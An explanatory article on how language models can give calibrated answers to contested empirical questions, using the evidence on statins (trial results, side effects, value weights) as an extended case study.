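# Calibrated answers to contested empirical questions: language models, mixed evidence and the case of statins

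## What makes an answer to a contested question calibrated?

A contested question is a factual question on which studies, experts or the public disagree. For example, people argue in medical journals and newspapers about whether statins do more good than harm. Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol, and doctors prescribe them widely to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Many people now put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's stated confidence is the degree of certainty expressed in its reply, either as a number ("about 80% likely") or in words ("almost certainly", "may"). A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often such claims prove true, so about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true.

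Anyone can count wet days to check whether rain forecasts are calibrated. Calibration is harder to check for claims about statins because there is nothing so easy to count. Part of the argument over statins is also not about evidence.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the text it has produced so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can yield different answers. If "probably" has a 60% chance of coming next and "possibly" has 30%, some users will read one word and some the other.

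A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but answers still vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Each reply is only one sample, so measuring a model's confidence requires asking more than once. The probability a model gives the word "yes" is the probability that "yes" comes next, which is different from the probability that a treatment works.

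### How reviewers grade evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that the groups differ, on average, only in the treatment. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start. A systematic review uses a set method to gather and weigh all the research on one question. It often pools the results into a best estimate with a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies.

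Reviewers then judge how far to trust the estimate, and a widely used scheme for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, has adopted GRADE, and *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cochrane reviewers apply it. They grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so the evidence on one treatment can be strong for deaths and weak for side effects. The definitions below paraphrase a table in *Nonpharmacological Treatment of Persistent Postconcussion Symptoms in Adults*, a review of concussion care.

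| GRADE level | What the reviewers believe |
|---|---|
| High | The estimate lies close to the true effect |
| Moderate | The estimate is probably close to the true effect, but could be substantially off |
| Low | The estimate may be substantially off |
| Very low | The estimate is likely to be substantially off |

In *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the grade for flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), conflicting results (inconsistency), patients or outcomes unlike the ones in question (indirectness), wide confidence intervals (imprecision), and signs that unwelcome results went unpublished (publication bias). According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, they can also raise it for a very large effect,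 an effect that grows with the dose, or remaining differences between the groups that would have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

None of GRADE's four definitions contains a percentage, so converting "moderate" to a figure such as 75% requires a judgement that GRADE does not supply.

### Strength of evidence, size of effect, truth

A grade is not a verdict on whether a treatment works, or how well, though it is easy to misread as one. Cochrane's example of compression stockings on flights of more than six hours, which Schünemann and colleagues reproduce, shows why.

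In nine trials, researchers checked 2,637 passengers for blood clots in the leg that cause no symptoms. Among low-risk passengers, about 10 in 1,000 develop such a clot without stockings and about 1 in 1,000 with them, and the certainty of this evidence is high. Stockings cut the relative risk by 90%, but the absolute risk reduction, the difference between the two shares, is 0.9 percentage points. The number needed to treat is about 111, which means that about 111 low-risk passengers must wear stockings to prevent one symptomless clot.

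The same table covers swelling, on a scale from 0 to 10. Passengers without stockings averaged between 6 and 9, depending on the trial, and stockings lowered the score by 4.7 points, a difference most travellers would notice. But the certainty is low, because nobody had validated the measurement and the assessments were not blind, so expectation may have influenced the scores. The evidence for this large effect is therefore weaker than the table's strong evidence for a small one.

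Stockings may still reduce swelling despite the low grade. Better trials might find the same 4.7-point difference or hardly any, and either result could earn a high grade, because reviewers can be highly certain that an effect is negligible. "The evidence is weak" and "it probably doesn't work" are therefore different claims, and a model can be right about one and wrong about the other.

It also matters which claim the grade applies to. No passenger in these trials, with or without stockings, developed a clot that caused symptoms. The high rating covers symptomless clots, and a model that cited it to say "stockings prevent dangerous clots" would claim more than the trials showed.

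### Three kinds of contested question

Sometimes studies disagree. Doctors may give children probiotics alongside antibiotics to limit diarrhoea. In another Cochrane example, five studies with a total of 897 children measured how long the diarrhoea lasted. The pooled estimate is that probiotics shortened it by 0.6 days, from an average of four, with a confidence interval from 1.18 days down to a trivial 0.02. The results varied widely between studies, and an estimated 79% of that variation was not due to chance. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence low. A model asked whether probiotics shorten diarrhoea should not sound sure either way.

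In other cases people accept the same numbers but weigh the outcomes differently. Guyatt and colleagues discuss corticosteroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital, where pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the smallest reduction worth having is 5 per 1,000, the whole interval exceeds it. If it is 10, part of the interval falls short, so reviewers lower their certainty that the benefit is important. Where to set this threshold is a value judgement, which Guyatt and colleagues leave to patients or the wider public. In a companion article, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) ask panels that issue recommendations to state the values behind them. A model can give a calibrated probability that steroids reduce deaths, but it can't give one that they are worth taking until somebody specifies what the benefit has to outweigh.

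People can also argue fiercely about a question that the evidence has settled. Large studies of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, some covering hundreds of thousands of children, found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated, yet people still argue about whether it causes autism. A calibrated answer is that it almost certainly does not. Replying that "experts disagree" would be fair for probiotics but badly wrong for this vaccine, even if both questions start equally heated arguments online.

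The argument over statins contains something of all three, which is part of why it makes a good test.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three forecasters judge the same 100 claims, of which 50 are true.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Claims that prove true |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% on all 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Ben | 80% on one half, 20% on the other | 40 of 50, then 10 of 50 |
| Carla | 99% on Ben's first half, 60% on his second | 40 of 50, then 10 of 50 |

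Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her numbers don't help readers judge which claims are more likely to be true. Ben is also calibrated, and his numbers separate a group of mostly true claims from a group of mostly false ones. Discrimination is this ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. Carla discriminates just as well as Ben because she sorts the claims into the same two halves, but her numbers are far too high.

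Carla's fault is easier to correct than Anna's. Once someone has checked Carla's record, they can read her "99%" as 80% and her "60%" as 20%, and she becomes as useful as Ben. Anna's answers can't be corrected this way because she has said the same thing about everything.

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Anna scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while Ben and Carla both score 0.8. Real models, like Carla, can have one ability without the other. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.737 and 0.752 at ranking scientific hypotheses, but their overall accuracy scores were not significantly better than that of a forecaster who, like Anna, always states the base rate.

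Calibration on its own can favour the worse forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five wins, so the "10%" claims come true 20% of the time and this forecaster looks miscalibrated, even though the forecast is far more useful. This is partly because the group is so small. With five names, the observed share can only be a multiple of 20%, never 10%.

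The trouble also depends on which claims are counted together. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses a broader definition, under which predictions are calibrated on a set when

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

where each p is a stated probability and each y is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if not. The better-informed forecaster's numbers add up to 0.975, very close to the one pope elected. The usual definition applies this test separately to each group of equal predictions, and there the same forecaster fails. On either version calibration belongs to a set of claims. A single answer of "80%" can be reasonable or unreasonable, but nobody can show it to be calibrated by itself.

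Calibration matters, even though Anna's forecasts have it, because people act on the numbers. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3, so an umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who minds getting wet less should use a higher threshold. A calibrated forecast lets each person apply their own threshold. If it actually rains on 60% of the days with a 25% forecast, they will all get wet more often than they expected. The same applies to patients who differ in how much a daily pill bothers them. Discrimination matters to them too, since Anna's constant 50% would lead a given person to the same decision every time.

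### What a probability means when no final answer comes

On the simplest view, a probability is a frequency, such as the share of heads in a run of coin tosses. This view does not fit a single claim such as "statins do more good than harm for healthy people over 75", which is either true or false, so its frequency of being true is 1 or 0. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the main alternatives to the frequency view.

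One view is that a probability is a degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, tied this to betting by saying that to believe a claim to degree 0.8 is to regard 80 pence as the fair price for a bet that pays a pound if the claim is true. Another view, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, is that a probability measures how strongly the present evidence supports a claim, so a claim could be very improbable even if everyone were irrationally certain of it. This view comes closest to what a person wants from a model on a medical question. But it is hard to apply, because Williamson declines to give a procedure for measuring such probabilities, and some philosophers doubt that they exist.

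The main difficulty arises with claims that nobody can ever verify. A bet on a claim pays out only if the claim is true and someone establishes that it is. The price a person will pay for the bet therefore reflects both conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out, and it cannot show how probable the person thinks an unverifiable claim is. Calibration cannot be measured for such claims either, because there are no outcomes to count.

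One response is to judge the method behind the number by its record on claims that were later settled. If about 80% of the treatment claims to which a model gave 80% probability held up once large trials reported, that is some reason to take its 80% seriously on a question still open. Höltgen argues along these lines but warns that a few grave decisions are too small a set to expect calibration on. The record also depends on which settled claims count as similar. Höltgen cites the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have reached a different figure. Similarly, a claim about statins could be compared with all medical claims, with claims about heart drugs, or only with those that had moderate-certainty evidence. Each choice may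 give a different success rate, and there is no purely logical basis for choosing among them.

Another response is to use somebody else's judgement in place of the missing outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays most forecasters according to how close their predictions are to that of the final forecaster, who has seen all the earlier ones. Tests of markets that settle without an outcome have given mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in which such a market predicted the proportion of balls that were black as accurately as an ordinary market did. But the participants may not have understood the difference between the two markets, in which case the result is weak evidence about the design.

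Researchers who test language models on medical questions score each answer against a reference label in place of the truth, such as an expert panel's judgement or the finding of a later review. This makes calibration measurable, but the scores reflect agreement with the people who wrote the labels, so a model loses marks for a correct answer when the label is wrong.

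## Are statins net beneficial, and for whom?

Statins clearly do more good than harm for people who already have vascular disease, meaning narrowed or blocked arteries. For a healthy 75-year-old, the benefit is smaller, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much that person minds taking a daily pill. A reference label for the claim "statins are net beneficial" therefore has to specify the type of patient.

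How much people benefit from statins depends mostly on their starting risk. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' (CTT) Collaboration is an academic group that pools individual patients' records from the large statin trials. Its earlier analyses found that each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, cuts the rate of major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by a little over a fifth. The relative reduction is about the same for low-risk and high-risk people, so those at high risk gain far more in absolute terms.

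### People with vascular disease and people at raised risk

The collaboration's latest report, *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026), gives typical benefits for 10,000 people who take an effective dose, such as 40 mg of atorvastatin a day, for five years. If they already have vascular disease (secondary prevention), the statin prevents major vascular events in about 1,000 of them, an absolute risk reduction of 10 percentage points and a number needed to treat of 10. If they are at increased risk but have not yet had an event (primary prevention), it prevents major vascular events in about 500, a number needed to treat of 20.

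These are round numbers, and "increased risk" covers a wide range of people, but nobody in the main dispute questions the benefit for people with vascular disease. The American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other bodies issued a joint cholesterol guideline in 2026. A physician named Sussman, quoted in Michigan Medicine's *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins*, says its advice has not changed for people with cardiovascular disease, diabetes, HIV or chronic kidney disease, who should all expect a recommendation to take a statin. The argument is mostly about the other people who now qualify.

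### Starting a statin after 70

The early trials included few older people, so doctors had little direct evidence on healthy people over 70 until 2026. The Australian STAREE trial (Statins in Reducing Events in the Elderly) then provided it. Its investigators, led by Sophia Zoungas of Monash University, randomly assigned 9,971 people aged 70 or over, all without cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia, to take either 40 mg of atorvastatin or a placebo each day. The trial was double-blind, so neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was taking which, and the median follow-up was 5.9 years.

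The trial had two primary outcomes. One was a first cardiovascular event, meaning a cardiovascular death, a non-fatal heart attack or stroke, or a procedure to reopen or bypass a heart artery. The other was dementia, lasting physical disability or death from any cause. The investigators call avoiding all three disability-free survival. The rates below are per 1,000 person-years and come from The Medical Republic's *Statins deliver for the over-70s* and GPnotebook's *STAREE trial*. A hazard ratio compares the rates in the two groups, so 0.70 means a rate 30% lower with atorvastatin.

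| Outcome in STAREE | Atorvastatin | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cardiovascular event | 10.9 | 15.5 | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.82) |
| Heart attack | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.75) |
| Artery procedure | 4.0 | 7.0 | 0.57 (0.45 to 0.72) |
| Stroke | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.87 (0.68 to 1.11) |
| Cardiovascular death | 2.4 | 2.4 | Equal rates |
| Death, dementia or lasting disability | 21.6 | 23.0 | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.05) |

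Atorvastatin prevented heart attacks and artery procedures. It may have prevented some strokes, but the confidence interval includes no effect. It made no visible difference to cardiovascular deaths and no significant difference to disability-free survival. Dementia was about equally common in both groups, with 290 cases on atorvastatin and 280 on placebo.

The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) gives the number needed to treat as 37, or about 27 fewer events per 1,000 people over six years. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that, in the same trial, 6.0% of the atorvastatin group and 8.3% of the placebo group had an event, a difference of only 23 per 1,000. Half of the participants were followed for less than 5.9 years, so these percentages miss events that would have occurred over the full period. Event rates account for the shorter follow-up, and their difference of 4.6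 per 1,000 person-years comes to 27 per 1,000 people over 5.9 years. Applying the ends of the confidence interval to the placebo rate gives a plausible range of roughly 16 to 36 fewer events per 1,000.

The gain may be larger for someone who keeps taking the pills. Almost half of the atorvastatin group stopped within five years, according to the Medical Letter, and the trial still counted them in that group. The participants were healthy volunteers living in the community, with an average age of 74.7, so the results are less informative about frail people or those in their late eighties.

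Another trial may settle part of the remaining question. *Pragmatic evaluation of events and benefits of lipid lowering in older adults* describes the design of PREVENTABLE, which compares the same dose of atorvastatin with placebo in a planned 20,000 adults aged 75 or over. The trial tests whether a statin helps people survive free of dementia and disability, an outcome on which STAREE found no clear effect.

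### Stopping a statin after 70

Many older people take a statin and want to know whether they can stop. In November 2026 Rodondi and colleagues published the STREAM trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial enrolled 1,880 people in Switzerland, the Netherlands and France (Campbell 2026, *STREAM*). All were at least 70, had two or more chronic conditions and no known cardiovascular disease, and had taken a statin for at least a year. Half of them stopped taking it and the rest continued.

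The main result was that stopping was "noninferior", which the investigators had defined in advance as losing fewer than 5.2 weeks free of heart attack, stroke or death over two years. People who stopped averaged 96.5 such weeks and people who continued averaged 98.5, a difference of 2.0 weeks with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7. Stopping met the definition because the whole interval is below 5.2, but it was still worse than continuing because the whole interval is above zero.

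Over the full follow-up, 12.7% of those who stopped statins had a heart attack or stroke or died, against 9.2% of those who continued (hazard ratio 1.38, interval 1.05 to 1.81). The investigators estimate one extra event over two years for every 40 people who stop. Rita Redberg, one of the study's authors, concludes that nobody can recommend stopping to this whole group, but that stopping is safe for most of them. Both statements fit the data, since 39 of those 40 would have no extra event.

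A smaller French trial, SAGA/SITE, seemed more reassuring. It followed 1,160 people aged 75 or over for three years. epocrates' *Can older adults safely stop statins?* (2026) reports that 7.2% of those who stopped died, compared with 7.9% of those who continued, and that major cardiovascular events occurred in 5.0% of those who stopped and 4.4% of those who continued. But the trial recruited only half the people planned, and about half as many of them died as expected. Carlos Guijarro, a Spanish specialist, estimates in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to discontinuation of statins for primary prevention* that the trial's chance of answering its main question fell from 90% to less than 50%. SAGA/SITE's finding of no difference therefore doesn't establish that stopping statins has no effect, and the larger STREAM trial is now evidence against that conclusion.

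Observational data are consistent with STREAM. Pharmacy Times' *Evidence at the Edge* describes an Italian study of 29,047 older people taking several medicines, in which those who stopped statins had more cardiovascular admissions and more deaths. This evidence is weak because people often stop preventive drugs when they are already getting sicker.

The 2026 guideline came out before these trials reported. Anderson, a member of its writing committee, advises doctors in the summary *Top Take-Home Messages for Geriatric Clinicians* to base decisions about stopping statins on more than age. For people over 75 without cardiovascular disease, the guideline recommends that doctors weigh risks and benefits before starting or stopping. Zoungas hopes STAREE will lead to firmer advice.

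### People at low risk

The estimated benefits for healthy younger adults are smaller and depend on more inference. In STAREE, the placebo group had a risk of about 9% over six years, and statins cut it by 30%, preventing 27 events per 1,000 people. If the same relative reduction applies at lower starting risks, treating 1,000 people with a 4% risk for six years would prevent 12 events, a number needed to treat of 83. At a 2% risk it would prevent 6, so 167 people would need to take a statin for six years to prevent one event.

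The CTT data support the assumption that the relative benefit holds at lower risk. The bigger gap in the evidence is on long-term use, since few trials lasted much longer than five years and a 45-year-old who starts a statin may take it for four decades. The benefit probably grows as that person ages and their risk rises, but no trial has followed people on a statin or placebo for long enough to confirm this or to measure the side effects of decades of use.

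Who should be treated also depends on how well doctors can predict risk. The 2026 guideline replaces an older formula with the PREVENT equations, which estimate ten-year risk for people aged 30 to 79. Switching formulas can alter a person's expected benefit from treatment even if their arteries are the same.

### Side effects

Statin leaflets list dozens of possible side effects, including memory loss and depression. Reith and colleagues investigated which of them statins cause. They collected every side effect in the British product information for five statins and merged similar terms into 66 outcomes, excluding muscle problems and diabetes, which the collaboration had already studied. They then compared how often each outcome occurred with a statin and with placebo in 19 trials, which had 123,940 participants and a median follow-up of 4.5 years.

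Like STAREE, all of these trials were double-blind. People who know they are taking a statin and have read the leaflet tend to notice aches or poor sleep and blame the pill. In a double-blind trial, both groups have the same expectations, so a real side effect shows up as a difference between them. Most of the side effects listed in the leaflets came from case reports and observational studies, which lack this protection.

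With 66 outcomes, the usual threshold for significance would flag about three by chance alone, so the researchers applied a stricter one. Only four passed:

| Outcome | Extra cases per 10,000 people per year | Higher with a larger dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Raised liver enzymes (transaminases) | 9 | Yes |
| Other abnormal liver tests | 5 | Yes |
| Changes in urine, mainly protein | 3 | No clear increase |
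| Swelling (oedema) | 7 | No clear increase |

The dose comparison comes from four further trials that compared stronger with weaker statin treatment. A true drug effect usually grows with the dose, so Reith and colleagues doubt that statins cause the urine changes and swelling. The liver results look real, but the trials showed no excess of hepatitis or liver failure. They also showed no significant excess of memory loss, depression, poor sleep or any of the other remaining outcomes.

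Over about four years in these trials, 27.1% of people on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% on placebo, so most of these reports were not caused by the statin. Reith and colleagues estimate the true excess at about 1%, nearly all of it in the first year. Serious muscle damage is much rarer, with about one case per 10,000 people per year, and its most severe form affects two or three in 100,000. Statins also increase new diabetes diagnoses, more so at higher doses, mostly in people who were already close to the diagnostic threshold.

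Many patients feel worse on statins, and a British trial called SAMSON, which Wood and colleagues published in 2020, helps to explain why. It recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Over a year, each spent four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four without tablets, in random order, and scored their symptoms daily from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin, so the increase on the placebo was about 90% of the increase on the statin. This is the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms. The symptoms were real, so the trial does not justify telling such patients that nothing is wrong.

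The CTT researchers calculate that their analysis had about an 80% chance of detecting a 9% relative increase in an outcome that affects 1% of people a year, but it could have missed rarer harms. Its participants averaged 63 years of age, and Héctor Bueno, a cardiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Statins cause almost none of the side effects listed* (2026), points out that such trials usually leave out older patients with several illnesses. STREAM partly fills this gap, because its participants averaged 77.5 years of age and all had several conditions. Those who stopped their statin did not have noticeably better quality of life, less pain or fewer falls. They knew they had stopped, which if anything should have made them more likely to report relief.

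### The critics' case

In *What do statins really offer the over 70s?*, Maryanne Demasi (2026), a journalist and longstanding critic of statin prescribing, bases her argument on the STAREE results. She writes that a drug people take for life should help them live longer or better, and that statins did neither in healthy older adults. The figures behind her view are not in dispute. Although the benefit can be described as "30% fewer events", about 97 in 100 people in STAREE's age group would take atorvastatin for six years without avoiding an event. Cardiovascular deaths were equal, and disability-free survival hardly changed.

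The Medical Republic reports that 80% of deaths in STAREE were not from cardiovascular disease, so even a drug that prevented a quarter of cardiovascular deaths would lower total deaths by only 5%. The published rates imply roughly 70 cardiovascular deaths in each group, too few to reveal a modest benefit. For disability-free survival, the interval runs from a 16% improvement to a 5% worsening. Demasi is right that STAREE gives no evidence that statins lengthen life, but the trial does not rule out a gain. The evidence that statins prevent deaths is much stronger in people with vascular disease.

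The other reply is about what counts as living better. Someone who avoids a heart attack or a bypass operation has gained something, even if they would have recovered within months and never entered the disability figures. Borislava Mihaylova, a health economist at Oxford, objected to SAGA/SITE on similar grounds, calling its emphasis on deaths from all causes unhelpful. A larger trial would not end this part of the disagreement, because it is about values.

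Critics also distrust the source of the evidence. Drug companies sponsored many of the older trials, and the cardiologist José Luis López Sendón notes in the Spanish round-up that they generally own the data. The companies supplied it to the CTT Collaboration for restricted use, so sceptics cannot simply download the records and repeat the side-effect analysis. Some companies also held back data over privacy concerns, though this affected less than 1% of participants.

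Defenders answer that charities and public bodies, not companies, paid for the CTT analysis, and that statins are now cheap generic drugs from many manufacturers. Some defenders have ties too, including Guijarro, who has accepted fees from companies that sell statins, and Mihaylova, who belongs to the CTT Collaboration. STAREE addresses the concern about conflicts of interest better than either side's declarations do, because this new double-blind trial, part-funded by Australia's National Heart Foundation, found the benefit again. It does less to address the complaint about side effects, where independent researchers still lack access to most of the pooled records.

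Overstating the side effects of statins can also harm patients. In 2012 and 2013, published articles claimed that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of patients. Reith and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200,000 people in Britain then stopped taking statins within six months, which could lead to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable cardiovascular events over a decade. They want regulators to shorten the leaflets. López Sendón agrees that the leaflets should change but finds it understandable that regulators are more cautious than the trial results alone would require, since they also consider case reports and patients whom trials exclude.

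### Why "net beneficial" needs value weights

Adding up benefits and harms requires a common unit. The calculation below measures both in average cardiovascular events of the kind STAREE counted. It estimates how unpleasant six years of daily pills would have to be to cancel the benefit.

For 1,000 people like those in STAREE, atorvastatin prevents about 27 events over six years. Its two main side effects are muscle symptoms and diabetes. The drug will cause muscle symptoms in about 10 of the 1,000, based on Reith and colleagues' figure of 1%. *AHA’s Statement on the Safety Profile of Statins*, from the American Heart Association, cites a pooled analysis with 2 extra cases of diabetes per 1,000 patient-years, or about 12 per 1,000 people over six years. That analysis covered other patients and doses, so 12 is a rough guide.

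Let *d* be how bad a new case of diabetes is compared with an average event, *m* how bad the muscle symptoms are, and *b* how much one person minds six years of pills and check-ups. Then

net benefit per 1,000 people = 27 − 12*d* − 10*m* − 1,000*b*

The burden *b* has the large multiplier because all 1,000 people bear it, while only a few have an event or a side effect. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even burden:

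| Weight on diabetes (*d*) | Weight on muscle symptoms (*m*) | Left after side effects | Break-even burden of the pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 events | 2.7% of an event |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 24.1 events | 2.4% of an event |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 19 events | 1.9% of an event |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 events | 1.0% of an event |

On the second row's figures, a person should take the statin if they would not accept a chance of a cardiovascular event 2.4 percentage points higher in exchange for six years without the pill. If an average event is as bad as losing a year of good health, the break-even burden is nearly nine days over six years, or about six minutes a day. Many people spend far less time than that on a pill and never think about it, but others dislike being a patient at all, and for them the burden could easily be higher.

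The answer also depends on the uncertainty in the trial's estimate. If the true benefit is 16 events prevented, near the bottom of the plausible range, the net benefit in the second row is still 13 events, to be weighed against the burden of taking the pills, but in the last row the side effects alone outweigh the benefit. For people at low risk, among whom statins prevent 6 events per 1,000, the net benefit is already negative in the third row, assuming that side effects are equally common at that risk.

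The choice of which outcome to count can matter more than any of the factors above. A person who cares only about heart attacks starts from about 12 prevented per 1,000. Demasi counts deaths, dementia and disability, which gives a starting figure of about 8 per 1,000, with an interval that includes zero. She and the STAREE investigators can therefore agree on every number in the trial and still reach opposite conclusions.

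Researchers can build such weights into a model. BMJ Group's *Findings back consideration of these drugs for most over-70s, say researchers* describes a model of lifetime effects in which statins were cost-effective for older people with and without earlier cardiovascular disease, though the risk reductions were much smaller in those without. A result like that supports offering statins widely, but it doesn't establish how much a particular patient should mind taking the pill.

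No guideline panel issued the grades below, which apply GRADE's levels informally to the evidence above.

| Claim | Evidence strength | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Statins prevent vascular events in people with vascular disease | High | How much a given patient gains |
| They prevent first events in people at raised risk | High | How accurately doctors can predict risk |
| Starting one after 70 prevents first cardiovascular events in healthy people | High for the combined outcome, moderate for its size | The effect on stroke, and in frail or much older people |
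| Starting one after 70 prolongs life free of disability | Low; STAREE found no significant difference | Whether a small gain exists, which PREVENTABLE may show |
| Stopping one after 70 raises the risk of an event or death | Moderate | Who can stop safely, and what happens after two years |
| They prevent events in people at low risk | Moderate; the absolute gain is small | Benefits and harms over several decades |
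| They raise the risk of diabetes and, slightly, of muscle symptoms | High | The size of the diabetes risk in healthy people over 70 |
| They do not commonly cause memory loss, depression or poor sleep | Moderate to high | Rare effects, and patients whom the trials left out |
| They are net beneficial for a healthy person over 70 | No single grade applies | How that person weighs events, side effects and a daily pill |

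## How does a hedged answer differ from a calibrated one?

A hedge is a word or caveat that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "the evidence is mixed". A calibrated answer includes hedges only where the evidence is weak, whereas a merely hedged answer weakens every claim equally, so readers can't use its hedges to judge the evidence. The table gives three possible replies to "Do statins help healthy people over 70?"

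| Type of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flat | Yes, statins help healthy people over 70. |
| Hedged | Statins may help some older people, but the evidence is mixed and experts disagree. There can be side effects and everyone is different, so talk to your doctor. |
| Calibrated | Statins almost certainly prevent some heart attacks. If 1,000 healthy people over 70 take one for six years, about 27 fewer will have a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Nobody has shown that they live longer or stay free of disability, though a small gain is possible. Few frail people joined the trials, so the benefit for them is less certain. Whether it is worth a daily pill depends partly on how much you mind taking one. |

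Calibration is a property of sets of claims, so "calibrated answer" is shorthand here for an answer that states each claim with the confidence its evidence supports.

The flat answer is closer to the evidence than the hedged one on the main point, because statins do prevent cardiovascular events in this group. But "help" could also mean "help people live longer", and the flat answer gives the same "yes" to that, although the evidence for it is weak. The hedged answer is harder to fault because every statement in it is true in some sense. For example, experts do disagree, but mostly about whether the benefit is worth taking a daily pill and hardly at all about whether it exists.

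### Telling the two apart

One way to tell a hedged answer from a calibrated one is to check whether the wording would change if the evidence did. The STAREE trial, which reported in 2026, would not have changed the hedged answer, but a calibrated answer from 2025 would have been less sure about heart attacks. A rougher test is to change the topic. The hedged answer sounds just as natural about vaccines and autism, where it is badly wrong, as about probiotics, where it is roughly fair.

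Models vary their wording between topics. In *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science*, researchers interviewed older versions of ChatGPT, which described climate change as "well-established" but genetically modified food as a subject of "ongoing research and debate", adding that scientists generally consider it safe. People argue about climate change too, so public controversy alone does not explain the difference. Someone would have to grade the evidence on both topics to judge whether the difference in wording was the right size.

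*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared how models worded their right and wrong answers when nobody had asked them how sure they were. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge was a weak sign of error. But about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Firmness of wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

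A calibrated answer also rules out some possible findings. "Statins may help some older people" is compatible with preventing 1 event per 1,000 people or 200, and no trial result could prove it wrong. The calibrated answer would be wrong if further large trials found no fall in heart attacks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model can avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". An answer that excludes nothing avoids error in much the same way.

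An uncertain answer can still rule out many possibilities. For the probiotics trials, a model could reply that the treatment may shorten a child's diarrhoea by about half a day, that the true effect could be close to zero, and that a reduction of two days is unlikely. However, checking what an answer rules out does not catch overconfidence, because the flat "yes" also rules out many possibilities. To detect its overconfidence, someone has to change the evidence and see whether the model still answers "yes".

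A calibrated answer also uses caveats that specify which fact is missing. "Few frail people joined the trials" describes a particular gap, and readers can judge whether it affects them, whereas "everyone is different" applies to every treatment. "Talk to your doctor" is more useful when the answer adds what to ask about, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease, either of which strengthens the case for a statin.

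### Two opposite errors

A model can make a settled claim sound uncertain, as in "Scientists are still debating whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism". It can also make a weakly supported claim sound certain, as in "Compression stockings greatly reduce swelling on long flights", where the evidence for such a large effect is of low certainty.

Softening often takes the form of false balance, presenting two positions as if they had similar support when the evidence strongly favours one. An answer can cover both sides without doing this. For example, it can describe the claim that vaccines cause autism, explain why people came to believe it and state that large studies found no such effect. This approach may even persuade more people, as *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* found a modest advantage for two-sided corrections of health misinformation over one-sided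 ones.

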